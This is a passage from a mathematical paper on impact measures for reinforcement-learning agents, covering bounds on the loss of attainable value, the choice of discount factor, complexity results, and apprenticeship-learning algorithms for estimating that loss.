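The gain of 0.2 assumes that the robot can open the shortcut only now. If it could break the vase at any later step, F would include the plan of waiting one step and then breaking it. With γ = 0.99 and no reward during the wait, that plan reaches (1.188, 0), so the gain from breaking the vase now falls to 0.012, while the loss is still 1. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related result for power, the average attainable value. At γ = 1, an agent that can stay in its current state cannot increase its power by leaving, because staying preserves every option.

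### A bound for changes the agent can undo

Now suppose that the agent would be in state s if it did nothing, and that the action puts it in state s′ instead. From s′, some policy is certain to bring it back to s in k steps. Let C be the convex hull of the one-step feature vectors φ(s,a), and let D be its diameter, the largest value of h_W(x − u) for any two points x and u in C. Then

worst-case loss ≤ (1 − γ^k)·D.

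To prove this, take any weights w in W, and let x be the feature expectation of the best policy from s. From s′, the agent can return to s and then follow that policy. The k steps of the return trip have a total weight of 1 − γ^k, so they contribute (1 − γ^k)·u, where u is a weighted average of one-step features and therefore lies in C. The remaining steps contribute γ^k·x. The whole plan has the feature expectation

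y = (1 − γ^k)·u + γ^k·x, and so x − y = (1 − γ^k)·(x − u).

The point x is also in C. The agent may have a better plan than this one, so the loss under w is at most w·(x − y), which is at most (1 − γ^k)·D. The argument applies to each w separately, without the minimax theorem, so it also holds for weight sets that are not convex, including a finite list of auxiliary rewards.

For γ = 0.99 and k = 5, γ^k is 0.951 and the factor 1 − γ^k is 0.049. Suppose the robot leaves the vase alone, goes to a storeroom five steps away, and can neither work nor tend the flowers on the way back. Its feature set in the storeroom is the triangle scaled by 0.951, and the worst-case loss is 0.049. The diameter D is 2, the ℓ1 distance between working and tending the flowers, so the bound is 0.098, twice the true loss. The bound is exact if the robot cannot avoid working on its way back. Under the weights (−1,1),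 it would then earn −1 per step during the trip instead of 1, losing 0.098 in total.

Published bounds cover several special cases. With one indicator feature per state and weights between 0 and 1, D equals 1, which gives the normalized form of the bound in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Turner and colleagues prove an average version for two states that can reach each other in one step with certainty. If all rewards lie between b and c, the power of the two states differs by at most (c − b)(1 − γ). *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers agents that repeat each action several times. It proves that in a deterministic process where the agent can undo every move in one step, taking an action twice instead of once lowers unnormalized value by at most four times the largest one-step reward, for any γ. After multiplication by 1 − γ, the loss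 goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

The bound on the loss depends only on the time needed to return from s′ to s, which can be very different from the time needed to get from s to s′. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, discuss what happens when a planner ignores this difference. An agent falls through thin ice in one step and can never get out. A planner that measures travel time with a symmetric distance also puts the way out at one step, so by the triangle inequality it calculates that the fall adds at most one step to the time needed to reach any goal.

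Bounding the gain requires a route in the other direction, from s to s′. If the agent can take that route in j steps, the same proof shows that the gain is at most (1 − γ^j)·D. The vase example has no such route because the shortcut is available only now, so the gain of 0.2 doesn't shrink as γ approaches 1.

### Random return times

If the return takes a random number of steps T, the trip has an expected weight of 1 − E[γ^T], and the agent then continues from s as before. The proof otherwise stays the same and gives

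worst-case loss ≤ (1 − E[γ^T])·D,

where γ^T counts as zero if the agent never returns. By Jensen's inequality, E[γ^T] is at least γ^{E[T]}. A trip with a mean of five steps therefore has a factor of at most 0.049 at γ = 0.99, however variable its length.

Since 1 − γ^n is at most n(1 − γ), the normalized loss is also at most (1 − γ)·E[T]·D. Research on average rewards uses similar bounds. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, define the diameter of a decision process as the longest expected travel time between any two states under the fastest policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Multinomial Logistic Function Approximation* (2024) combines known results to show that if the diameter is finite, the normalized attainable value of every state differs from the best long-run average reward by at most (1 − γ) times the diameter. *Predictive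 Control and Regret Analysis of Non-Stationary MDP with Look-ahead Information* (2024) proves a related bound for changing environments by the same argument, in which an agent in a bad state catches up with one in a good state and then imitates it. So if the agent can get from every state to every other, the worst-case change of every action goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A loss can remain in this limit only if an action cuts the agent off from something.

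Some return trips can fail. In another version of the ice example from Chowdhury and colleagues, the direct path takes 10 steps, but with probability 0.5 the agent falls through and is stuck until the episode ends at step 50. The direct path therefore takes 30 steps on average, so a safe detour of 20 steps is better. Suppose that a robot could return to its old state only by such a ten-step crossing. At γ = 0.99, E[γ^T] would be 0.5 × 0.904 = 0.452, and the factor in the bound would be 0.548. A bound based on E[T] would be useless, because the robot might never return and the mean return time is therefore infinite.

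The reachability of s from s′ is the highest E[γ^T] over all return policies, and Krakovna and colleagues call 1 minus the reachability the unreachability measure. The worst-case loss is therefore at most D times the unreachability of s. They also prove that as γ approaches 1, reachability approaches the agent's highest achievable probability of ever returning. The bound therefore approaches D times the lowest achievable probability of never returning. For the robot that has to cross the ice, this limit is 0.5·D.

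Unreachability gives only an upper bound, and a loose one for many irreversible actions. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases that the agent can break one at a time. Unreachability is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or both. Relative reachability without discounting is 1/2 after the first vase breaks, and the same formula gives 3/4 after the second. If each intact vase is a feature and the weights lie in the box, the worst-case loss is 1 after the first and 2 after the second, so it is proportional to the number of broken vases.

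Requiring a return to exactly the same state is also stricter than necessary. If the agent can get back only to a state t, and being in t instead of s has a worst-case loss of ρ, the bound becomes (1 − γ^k)·D + γ^k·ρ. If the robot can replace the broken vase with an identical one within five steps, and the features do not distinguish the two, ρ is zero and the factor is again 0.049. A measure based on the original state can give no credit for such repairs. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, an agent that pushes a box to the right can push it back, but ends up on the other side of the box. The unreachability penalty is therefore as large as for pushing the box irreversibly into a corner, and agents trained with it took the shorter path and left the box in the corner.

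### The effect of the discount factor

The discount factor determines how clearly the measure distinguishes temporary from permanent changes. The table compares the trip to the storeroom with two ways of losing the vase. In the last column, the action starts a process that destroys the vase after five steps, and the robot cannot stop it. The robot can tend the flowers until then, so the worst-case loss is γ⁵.

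| γ | Five-step detour | Vase breaks now | Vase breaks after five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.969 | 1 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.410 | 1 | 0.590 |
| 0.99 | 0.049 | 1 | 0.951 |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.995 |

These are distances between next-state feature sets, without the factor γ for the first step.

At γ = 0.99, breaking the vase counts about twenty times as much as the detour. At γ = 0.5, the two count almost equally, and the detour counts about thirty times as much as the delayed but permanent loss. A penalty with such a low γ would discourage the robot from walking to the storeroom but hardly discourage it from starting the process that destroys the vase. The detour and the delayed loss count equally when γ⁵ = ½, or γ ≈ 0.87. A detour of k steps counts half as much as a permanent loss of the same features when k is about 0.69/(1 − γ), which is 7 steps at γ = 0.9 and 69 at γ = 0.99. To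 keep a five-step detour below 1 percent of a permanent loss, the designer needs a γ of at least about 0.998.

Experiments with related penalties are consistent with this. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues found that a low γ penalized the agent heavily just for moving, because the auxiliary values depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. In the gridworld where the agent must avoid pushing a crate into a corner, the best γ was about 0.996. At that γ, the factor for a five-step return is 0.02.

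Even a small penalty on reversible changes can matter if the agent incurs it repeatedly. In the conveyor-belt task with the inaction baseline, Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent trained with relative reachability and a discount factor of 0.99 put the rescued vase back on the belt. Without discounting, the agent left the vase off the belt if the penalty counted only losses of reachability, because taking it off was reversible and incurred no penalty. If the penalty also counted gains, the agent put the vase back with or without discounting.

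Attainable values are harder to learn when γ is very close to 1, and Turner and colleagues attribute the decline in performance above 0.996 to this. For a single known reward and a sampling plan fixed in advance, Zurek and Chen prove that the number of sampled transitions needed to find a policy within ε of the optimum grows as 1/((1 − γ)³ε²). Their ε refers to unnormalized value. For a fixed accuracy in normalized value, the number grows as 1/(1 − γ), so going from 0.99 to 0.999 requires ten times as many samples.

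The designer can use one discount factor for the task and another for the measure. Two different factors arise naturally in a model from *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022). The agent does not know the correct reward at first, but learns it with probability p at each step. Until then, the best policy weighs the expected reward against the average attainable value under the rewards that might be correct. It discounts its own future steps by (1 − p)γ, but the attainable values use γ. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.1, the agent plans with a factor of 0.891 and values its later options with a factor of 0.99. A five-step detour would count for 0.44 of a permanent loss at the first factor, but counts for 0.049 at the second.

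## Complexity results: when the distance can be computed exactly

The errand example is easy because its feature sets are a square and a triangle, so a reader can draw them and see which corner determines the distance. With thousands of states and twenty features, a computer has to find that corner, and how long this takes depends largely on how the designer describes the two sets.

### Corners and half-spaces

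A vertex description of a polytope is a list of its corners. A half-space description is a list of linear inequalities that together define it, such as 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1 for the unit square. Either list can be much longer than the other. In 20 dimensions, a box has 40 inequalities and 1,048,576 corners, while the ℓ1 ball has 40 corners and 1,048,576 inequalities. Software can convert one description into the other, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. According to *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (Sadraddini and Tedrake, 2019), this often makes conversion impractical beyond two or three dimensions.

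König proves that the distance can be computed in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length) if both sets are given as lists of corners. The point of one polytope furthest from the other is always a corner, so an algorithm can find the distance from each listed corner to the other set and keep the largest. Lists of 50 and 30 corners require solving 80 small optimization problems. These are linear programs if the weights lie in a box or have absolute values that sum to at most 1, and convex quadratic programs if the distance is Euclidean.

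If one or both sets are described by half-spaces, computing the ℓ1 or Euclidean distance between them is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. König proves this using only the special case where one set is just the origin. In that case, the action leaves the agent unable to collect any feature, so the worst-case loss is the largest attainable value over all rewards in the class. For one known reward, the attainable value can be computed with a linear program. When the weights range over a box, the largest attainable value occurs at one of the box's 2^d corners, because attainable value is convex in the weights, and no known algorithm avoids exponential time in every case.

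König also considers whether the problem becomes easier when the number of features, d, is small. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence that no algorithm has a running time of some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the input's length, and that the power has to grow with d. König proves W[1]-hardness for the Euclidean distance whenever at least one of the two descriptions uses half-spaces. For the ℓ1 distance, which corresponds to box weights, the proof covers the case where both descriptions use half-spaces but not the case where only one does. König leaves open the complexity of the distance defined as the largest difference in any single coordinate.

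### Feature sets as projections

A feature set normally comes in neither form, but as a projection of the occupancy polytope into d dimensions. The designer knows the transition probabilities, which determine the flow constraints, and these give the polytope a short half-space description. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, it has 5,000 variables, 1,000 equations and 5,000 inequalities. Kellner (2015), in *Containment Problems for Projections of Polyhedra and Spectrahedra*, notes that eliminating the extra variables to get the half-spaces of a projection can produce exponentially many inequalities.

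Let F again be the feature set without the action and G the feature set with it. The loss is zero exactly when G contains F, so testing for zero loss is a containment problem. Kellner proves that this problem is coNP-complete if G is given as a projection and F as a projection or a list of half-spaces. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof, and the coNP-complete problems are the hardest of these. Here, the short proof is a point of F outside G, which a computer can check with linear programs.

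The proof builds on Freund and Orlin's 1985 result that it is coNP-complete to decide whether a polytope described by half-spaces lies inside one described by corners. A polytope described by corners is a projection, since each of its points comes from a list of mixing probabilities over the corners. Kellner and Theobald (2014), in *Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes*, add that the problem remains hard even if the inner set is a cube and the outer set is a linearly transformed ℓ1 ball.

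| Description of F | G listed by corners | G listed by half-spaces | G a projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corners | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Half-spaces | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Projection | coNP-complete | Polynomial | coNP-complete |

The middle column is easy because each half-space of G limits w·y for one weight vector w. Solving one planning problem per half-space gives the attainable value under w without the action, which is then checked to see whether it exceeds the limit. This test determines only whether the loss is zero. If both sets are given as half-spaces, computing a positive loss is still NP-hard by König's theorem.

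### Hardness in planning problems

These results are about arbitrary polytopes. Yang proves that, for menus of first actions in graphs with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the special structure of occupancy polytopes does not make feature sets easier to compare.

Comparing an action with a no-op is a special case of checking a menu. If the agent can choose either one and the menu keeps only the action, the full feature set is the convex hull of F and G, and the menu's feature set is G. Under weights w, restricting the agent to the menu lowers attainable value by max{h_F(w), h_G(w)} − h_G(w), which is the fall in attainable value from F to G if there is one and zero otherwise. The menu's worst-case loss therefore equals the worst-case loss from F to G.

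By Yang's first theorem, on vertex coverage, the loss is zero exactly when the retained actions together achieve every corner of the full feature set. Mixing actions cannot replace a missing corner, because a corner is never an average of other points in the set. In Yang's freight terminal example, one bay gives access to the totals (0,0), (2,0) and (1,2), and a second gives access to (0,2) and (2,2). Together they cover the four corners of the square, so the terminal can close its other two bays without loss.

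The second theorem is that checking a menu is coNP-complete. Yang proves this by turning a logical formula into a planning problem. One example is the formula "x₁, or else not-x₁ and x₂". Without the action, the agent makes two moves. On move i it can collect one unit of feature i or nothing, so its possible totals are (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Each total represents a truth assignment, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

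With the action, the agent must first choose one of the formula's two alternatives, which fixes some of its moves. The first alternative requires x₁ to be true and allows the totals (1,0) and (1,1). The second allows only (0,1). The agent therefore cannot reach (0,0), the one assignment that makes the formula false. Under the weights (−1,−1), (0,0) scores 0 and every other total scores −1 or less, so the action causes a loss of 1.

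The same construction works for any formula made up of such alternatives, and the size of the graph stays polynomial in the size of the formula. (Yang's graphs have one more branch, which both actions share.) The loss is zero if the formula is a tautology (true under every assignment). If some assignment makes it false, the designer can give weight 1 to the variables that are true in that assignment and −1 to the others, and the missing total then exceeds all the others by at least 1. An algorithm that checks for zero loss could therefore recognize tautologies, which is a coNP-complete problem. Because of the gap of 1, deciding whether the loss is at most ε is also coNP-complete for every fixed ε below 1, so a rough answer can be as hard to get as an exact one.

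The problem is hard even when there are only two first actions, every outcome is certain, and no move adds more than one unit of one feature. Discounting does not make it easier, because dividing the features on move t by γ^t gives a discounted problem with the same totals. A backward pass through the graph quickly finds the best plan for any single reward, so the difficulty comes from the number of possible rewards.

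Finding a smallest lossless menu is harder still. Yang places it one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy, among problems of deciding whether some choice works against every response. An impact measure does not need to solve this problem, because the action to be judged is already known.

Computation is similarly hard when the designer compares the optimum with fixed recommendations. In *Flexible Near-Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty*, Song and Marrero (2026) let both rewards and transition probabilities vary within known limits. They prove that it is NP-hard to find a model under which the recommended actions lose more than a given amount, even with only one recommended action per state. They also cite Xu and Mannor's 2009 result that minimizing worst-case regret is NP-hard when only the rewards are uncertain.

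### Problems with few features or few corners

Yang's construction needs one feature per logical variable. If the number of features, d, is fixed, the check can become easy. With one feature, only the smallest and largest totals matter, and checking the weights 1 and −1 is enough to detect any loss. With more features, Yang considers graphs where each move adds at most one unit of one feature. After H moves, every total is a list of d whole numbers between 0 and H, so there are at most (H+1)^d totals. A backward pass finds all of them, and one linear program per total gives the loss. The method is therefore polynomial for each fixed d but practical only for small d. For 50 moves, the maximum number of linear programs is 2,601 with two features and about 17.6 billion with six.

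Without the restriction to unit steps, listing the corners can take more than polynomial time, even for d = 2. Suppose every road in a network has a travel time and a toll, and a driver minimizes time plus λ times the toll. The best route changes as λ increases, and researchers have constructed networks in which the number of changes grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. Yang points out that each of these routes gives a corner of a feature set with two features. These networks use travel times and tolls with many digits, so they don't contradict the result for unit steps. They also don't rule out an algorithm that finds the distance without listing the corners.

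Uncertain outcomes cause a similar problem. The vertex-coverage theorem and the distance formula still hold for expected totals, but there can be too many totals to list. In Yang's example, the first action leads to state i with probability 2^(i−1)/(2^m − 1), for i from 1 to m, and in each state the agent then collects either 0 or 1 unit of a single feature. Every combination of choices gives a different expected total, so 20 states produce more than a million. Only the totals 0 and 1 are corners, and a planner can find both immediately, so an algorithm that looks for corners can succeed even when listing all the totals is impractical.

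Yang's fourth theorem gives such an algorithm. It starts with a few corners, each found by planning for one reward, and computes the faces of their convex hull. It then plans for the reward that points outward from each face. If a plan reaches beyond a face, the algorithm adds the new corner and repeats these steps. If none does, it has found all the corners. For a feature set with v corners, the algorithm finds the smallest lossless menu in time 2^O(v) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. The result is exact, and the algorithm is fast enough if v is small, but a feature set can have 2^d corners, as when the agent can collect or skip each feature independently.

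When there are only a few features, a designer who can accept a small error can estimate the worst-case loss by testing a finite set of weight vectors. Suppose two features take values between 0 and 1, and attainable values are normalized by 1 − γ. The largest positive loss lies on the edge of the weight box, because scaling the weights up scales the loss up. If the designer tests 80 weight vectors spaced 0.1 apart around the edge, every other vector on the edge is within 0.05 of a tested one and differs from it in only one coordinate. Changing one weight by 0.05 changes the loss by at most 0.05, so the worst-case loss is at most 0.05 larger than the largest loss in the test. With six features, the same spacing requires about 39 million weight vectors, and the possible error rises to 0.25.

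### Test rewards that reveal every loss

Testing only the corners of the weight box misses the loss in Yang's third example, where the planner keeps the totals (0,0) and (0,4) and discards (1,2). The table gives the scores.

| Weights | Score of (0,0) | Score of (0,4) | Score of (1,2), discarded | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
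| (−1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second feature dominates the comparison at every corner of the box, so the loss appears only when the second weight is small compared with the first.

A finite list of rewards is enough if it has one weight vector for each corner of the full feature set, chosen so that this corner is strictly better than all the others. In the example, (0,−1) makes (0,0) the best corner, (0,1) makes it (0,4), and (1,0) makes it (1,2). If a menu preserves the attainable value under all three rewards, it can still reach all three corners, so it is lossless for every reward in the class. Yang proves this in general (Corollary 1), and the same list works for every menu. A linear program finds each weight vector once the corners are known. Yang also proves that for any v of at least 2, some problem with v corners needs v test rewards, so the list cannot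 always be shortened.

The test can miss a loss when an action creates new options, as in the example of the vase with the shortcut. The triangle F has a corner at (0,1), for tending the flowers, and the weights (0.9, 1) make it the best corner of F. But under these weights, breaking the vase raises the attainable value from 1 to 1.08, because work now counts for more. The test therefore misses the fall in attainable value from 1 to 0 under the weights (0,1). To avoid this, the designer should use the corners of the convex hull of F and G, which here are (0,0), (0,1) and (1.2,0). The weights for (0,1) must then also make it better than (1.2,0), which rules out (0.9, 1).

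The list can understate the size of a loss. In Yang's third example, the weights (0.6, 0.1) also make (1,2) strictly best, with a score of 0.8 compared with 0.4 and 0. A list that contained these weights instead of (1,0) would give a loss of 0.4, while the worst-case loss is 1.

Checking a different finite list of weights gives the exact worst-case loss. The list consists of the corners of the regions formed by dividing the weight box according to which corner y of G is best. Within a region, the loss is h_F(w) − w·y, which is convex in w, so its maximum lies at a corner of the region. In Yang's third example, the two retained totals tie when the second weight is zero. This line cuts the box in half and creates new corners at (1,0) and (−1,0), and (1,0) gives the full loss. There is one region for each corner of G, so this list can also be exponentially long.

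### Linear programs for upper and lower bounds

The distance from a single feature vector to a feature set is always quick to compute. Let z be the feature expectation of some policy that is available without the action, and let s′ be the state after the action. With box weights, the distance from z to F(s′) is the solution of

minimize t₁ + … + t_d

subject to −t_i ≤ z_i − Σ φ_i(u,a)·x(u,a) ≤ t_i for each feature i, with x ≥ 0 and x satisfying the flow constraints from s′.

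The sum runs over all states u and actions a. Yang gives this program for graphs with a fixed number of steps, and the discounted flow constraints work the same way. For the problem with 1,000 states and 5 actions, the program has 5,000 variables plus one per feature. The solution x is the occupancy measure of a policy that comes as close as possible to z after the action.

The program also produces a witness reward. Its dual, an equivalent maximization problem that solvers handle at the same time, finds the weights w in the box that maximize w·z − V_w(s′), and this maximum equals the distance. The attainable value without the action is at least w·z, so the loss under this reward is at least the distance from z. If z is the furthest corner, this reward produces the full worst-case loss; otherwise, the distance is only a lower bound on that loss. Choosing z is the hard part, and iterative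 algorithms can search for a good one.

Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear program gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If the loss is at most D, then every policy available without the action has a counterpart after it whose feature expectation is within D. Finding a separate counterpart for each policy is the hard problem, so their program instead looks for a single affine rule, a linear map plus a constant, that converts every occupancy measure available before the action into one available after it. The program chooses the rule that minimizes the largest distance D between the old and new feature expectations. Any such rule proves that the loss is at most its D, but separate counterparts may achieve a smaller D than any affine rule can.

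The bound is exact for the robot with the drained battery. The rule halves the probability of each errand, so a robot that would have done both now does each with probability ½. Its feature expectation changes by 1 in ℓ1 distance, which equals the true worst-case loss, and no other policy's feature expectation changes by more.

A small change to the example makes the bound loose. Suppose that without the action, the robot decides whether to water the plants and then, separately, whether to fetch the mail. After the action, it must choose one of four plans at the start: neither errand, plants only, mail only, or both. The feature set is the same square as before, so the true loss is zero. To imitate a policy that waters the plants with probability p and fetches the mail with probability q, the robot should choose the plan with both errands with probability pq, which is not an affine function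 of p and q. The best affine rule gives the intended plan a probability of ½ and each of the two plans that differ from it in one errand a probability of ¼. When the robot imitates a policy that does both errands, its features are then (¾,¾), at a distance of ½ from (1,1). The program therefore returns a bound of ½.

In a similar case, Sadraddini and Tedrake add a thin box to a triangle. Their program cannot verify that the resulting polytope contains itself when the inner and outer copies have different descriptions. It succeeds only after they shrink the inner copy to about two thirds of its size. This conflicts with their remark that the bound on the distance is zero whenever the two sets are equal.

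The evidence is better for zonotopes, which are linear images of boxes. Sadraddini and Tedrake tested more than 10,000 random zonotopes in 3 to 10 dimensions. They compared the most they could enlarge the inner set while keeping it inside the outer one with the most the program could verify. The difference was below 1 percent for nearly 98 percent of the zonotopes and never exceeded 10 percent. Kulmburg, Schäfer and Althoff (2024), in *Approximability of the Containment Problem for Zonotopes and Ellipsotopes*, prove that the program's scaling factor is always within a factor of √m of the correct one, where m is the number of dimensions of the box that produces the inner zonotope. But every zonotope is symmetric about its center, and many feature sets, including the triangle in the errand example, are not, so we can't infer from either result how tight the bound would be for an impact measure.

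Better general-purpose bounds may be hard to find. In *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling*, Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues (2026) study algorithms that can only test whether a point belongs to a set. They prove that, for general convex sets, no such algorithm can approximate the scaling factor in polynomial time to within a factor better than d/log d, up to a constant. For zonotopes inside a convex set, the limit is about the square root of d/log d, and they give an algorithm that achieves it. These limits apply only to algorithms restricted to membership tests, so one that also uses the flow constraints might do better.

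The size of the program is another obstacle. It has a variable for every pair of inequalities in the two descriptions, which comes to 25 million for two occupancy polytopes with 5,000 inequalities each. With box weights, the program must also include a description of the ℓ1 ball, which has 2^d half-spaces. A designer with many features would have to describe the ball as a projection instead, which could loosen the bound further.

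Suppose the designer allows a worst-case loss of at most 0.2. If the upper bound is 0.15, the action is within the limit for every reward in the class. If a witness reward has a loss of 0.3, the action exceeds the limit, which anyone can confirm by solving two planning problems for that reward. In the example with four complete plans, the upper bound is ½ and no witness exists, so neither method settles the question, and a cautious designer would forbid a harmless action. But the square has only four corners, and solving four point-to-set programs shows that the loss is zero. The largest loss among sampled rewards is only a lower bound on the worst case. It can certify an action only if the samples cover the weight box closely enough to limit the loss between them, as the 80 evenly spaced weight vectors do for two features.

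Any method of certifying actions will have gaps of this kind. When an action exceeds the limit, some deterministic policy has a feature expectation too far from the new feature set, and that policy is a short proof of the violation. Because the problem is coNP-complete, some actions within the limit have no short proof that they are within it, unless NP equals coNP. Certificates can still cover most practical cases. Song and Marrero use computable upper bounds in a study of blood-pressure treatment, with a limit of 0.03 quality-adjusted life-years. They could certify alternatives for 93.6 percent of the about 32 million adults with more than one admissible treatment, although finding violations is NP-hard in their setting too.

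## Finding the nearest achievable behaviour with apprenticeship learning

The linear program for the distance from a feature vector to a feature set needs a variable for every state and action. In a large environment, the designer may have only a planner, a program that returns a good policy for any given reward. Algorithms from apprenticeship learning, where an agent imitates an expert whose reward function is unknown, can approximate the distance using only a planner.

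### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the expert's reward is w·φ, with known features and unknown weights. Let e be the expert's feature expectation and y the learner's. For any weights of Euclidean length at most 1, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|w·e − w·y| ≤ ‖w‖·‖e − y‖ ≤ ‖e − y‖.

A learner whose feature expectation is within ε of the expert's therefore performs within ε of the expert under every such reward, and never has to find out which one is correct. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm looks for such a policy:

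1. Choose any policy and let y be its feature expectation.
2. Set w = e − y. If the length of w is at most ε, stop.
3. Find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ and compute its feature expectation v.
4. Move y to the point nearest to e on the line through y and v, and return to step 2.

The point y is always a weighted average of the feature expectations found so far, so an agent can achieve it by choosing among the corresponding policies at random. With d features, the agent needs at most d + 1 of these policies.

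To see why the distance shrinks, suppose that it is currently t. The expert's behavior is achievable, so the optimal policy for w scores at least as well as the expert, and v lies at least t away from y in the direction of w. Sideways, v can be at most R = √d/(1 − γ) away, the largest possible distance between two feature expectations if each feature lies between 0 and 1. By trigonometry, the new distance is at most t·R/√(R² + t²). Abbeel and Ng conclude that the algorithm stops after at most

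O( d/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( d/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

rounds. With 20 features, values normalized by 1 − γ, and ε = 0.1, the inequality in their proof gives about 15,200 rounds.

### Using a lost option as the expert

The only information about the expert that the algorithm uses is the vector e, which need not come from a demonstration. To measure impact, the designer can take a feature vector z that was achievable without the action, use it as e, and plan from the state s′ after the action. (Abbeel and Ng draw the starting state from a distribution, so the method also covers actions with uncertain outcomes.) If z is still achievable, the distance shrinks to zero. Otherwise, it should converge to the distance from z to F(s′), but then the algorithm needs two changes, because the proof above applies to achievable targets.

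*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) provides the first change. It shows that the projection algorithm is a case of the Frank–Wolfe method, which minimizes a convex function over a convex set by repeatedly maximizing linear functions over it. Here the convex function is half the squared distance to the target, and maximizing a linear function means planning for one reward. If the target is outside the set, the nearest point to it on the line in step 4 can lie beyond v. The algorithm must then stop at v, because there may be no policy that achieves a point beyond it.

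The second change is to the stopping rule, since the length of w may never fall to ε. In every round,

(w·z − w·v)/‖w‖ ≤ distance from z to F(s′) ≤ ‖w‖.

The upper bound holds because y is achievable. The lower bound is the amount by which z outscores the best policy after the action, under the weights w/‖w‖. The designer can stop once the two bounds are within ε of each other. Their difference is w·(v − y)/‖w‖, and the numerator is known as the Frank–Wolfe gap. According to *FrankWolfe.jl* (2021), the gap is a common stopping criterion for the method in general. Here it takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm has already computed v.

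The final weights, scaled to length 1, are a witness reward. Under this reward, the attainable value without the action is at least the value of z, so taking the action lowers the attainable value by at least the lower bound.

For example, suppose the drained battery also makes the robot unreliable. Without the action, it could do both errands, so z = (1,1). After the action, it can attempt only one errand. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if it tries to water the plants and 0.4 if it tries to fetch the mail. If we ignore discounting, F(s′) has corners (0,0), (0.8,0) and (0,0.4). The algorithm starts from the policy of doing nothing.

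| Round | Current point y | Weights w = z − y | Best response v | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.8, 0) | 0.849 | 1.414 |
| 2 | (0.8, 0) | (0.2, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 0.784 | 1.020 |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.12) | (0.44, 0.88) | Either errand | 0.984 | 0.984 |

In round 1, the nearest point to (1,1) on the line is (1,0), which the robot can no longer achieve, so the algorithm stops at (0.8,0). In round 2, it moves 30 percent of the way toward (0,0.4). In round 3, the bounds meet. The robot can now come closest to doing both errands by attempting the plants with probability 0.7 and the mail with probability 0.3. The witness reward gives the mail twice the weight of the plants, and under it the attainable value falls from 1.34 to 0.36. The lower bound fell between rounds 1 and 2, so a designer who stops early should keep the highest lower bound found so far.

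Most problems take more rounds. The Frank–Wolfe bound that Zahavy and colleagues use implies that after n rounds, with normalized values,

‖z − y‖² ≤ (distance from z to F(s′))² + 4d/(n + 1).

For 20 features and an accuracy of 0.1, this requires about 8,000 rounds if z is achievable, but about 730 if its distance is 0.5. Convergence can be slow because the basic algorithm can reduce the weight of a useless early policy only by adding other policies. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which remove this weight directly, and prove that the error then shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The rate depends on the shape of the feature set, and they leave open how to bound it using the properties of the decision process. In their tests on a 5×5 gridworld and a driving simulator, the version with away steps got clearly closer to the expert in the same number of rounds.

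### A game between weights and policies

The projection algorithm measures Euclidean distance, which corresponds to weights of length at most 1. For other weight sets, the designer can use the method in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007), which describes imitation as a zero-sum game. One player picks a policy and the other picks nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The policy player maximizes the learner's advantage over the expert, w·y − w·e, and the weight player minimizes it.

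Their algorithm begins with equal weights. In each round, the planner finds an optimal policy for the current weights. The algorithm then multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the better the policy did on that feature compared with the expert. After rescaling, features on which the policy fell short have a larger share of the total. The algorithm outputs a policy that picks one of the T policies found, each with probability 1/T. With an exact planner and exact feature expectations, T = 9 ln d/(2(ε′(1 − γ))²) rounds are enough for an error of ε = 3ε′. For an error of 0.1 in normalized values, about 12,100 rounds are enough with 20 features and 21,500 with 200. Abbeel and Ng's proof gives 15,200 and 198,000, although for a different distance.

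For an achievable expert, the value of the game is at least zero, since the learner can always copy the expert. If the expert is a lost option z, the value can be negative, and its magnitude is then the loss L relative to z. The argument for convergence still works. In each round, the weights w_t produce a loss of w_t·z − V_{w_t}(s′), which is at most L. Multiplicative updates guarantee that the average of these losses falls short of what the best fixed weights would have achieved against the same policies by at most some small δ. Those fixed weights achieve h_W(z − ȳ), where ȳ is the policies' average feature expectation, and this is at least L because ȳ is achievable. So h_W(z − ȳ) is at most L + δ, and at least one of the weight vectors w_t is a witness for a loss of at least L − δ.

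With the unreliable battery, the weights start at (½,½) and the planner chooses the plants. The shortfall is 0.2 on the plants and 1 on the mail, so weight moves to the mail. When the mail's weight exceeds ⅔, the planner switches to the mail. The weights then stay close to (⅓,⅔), where the loss is 0.73.

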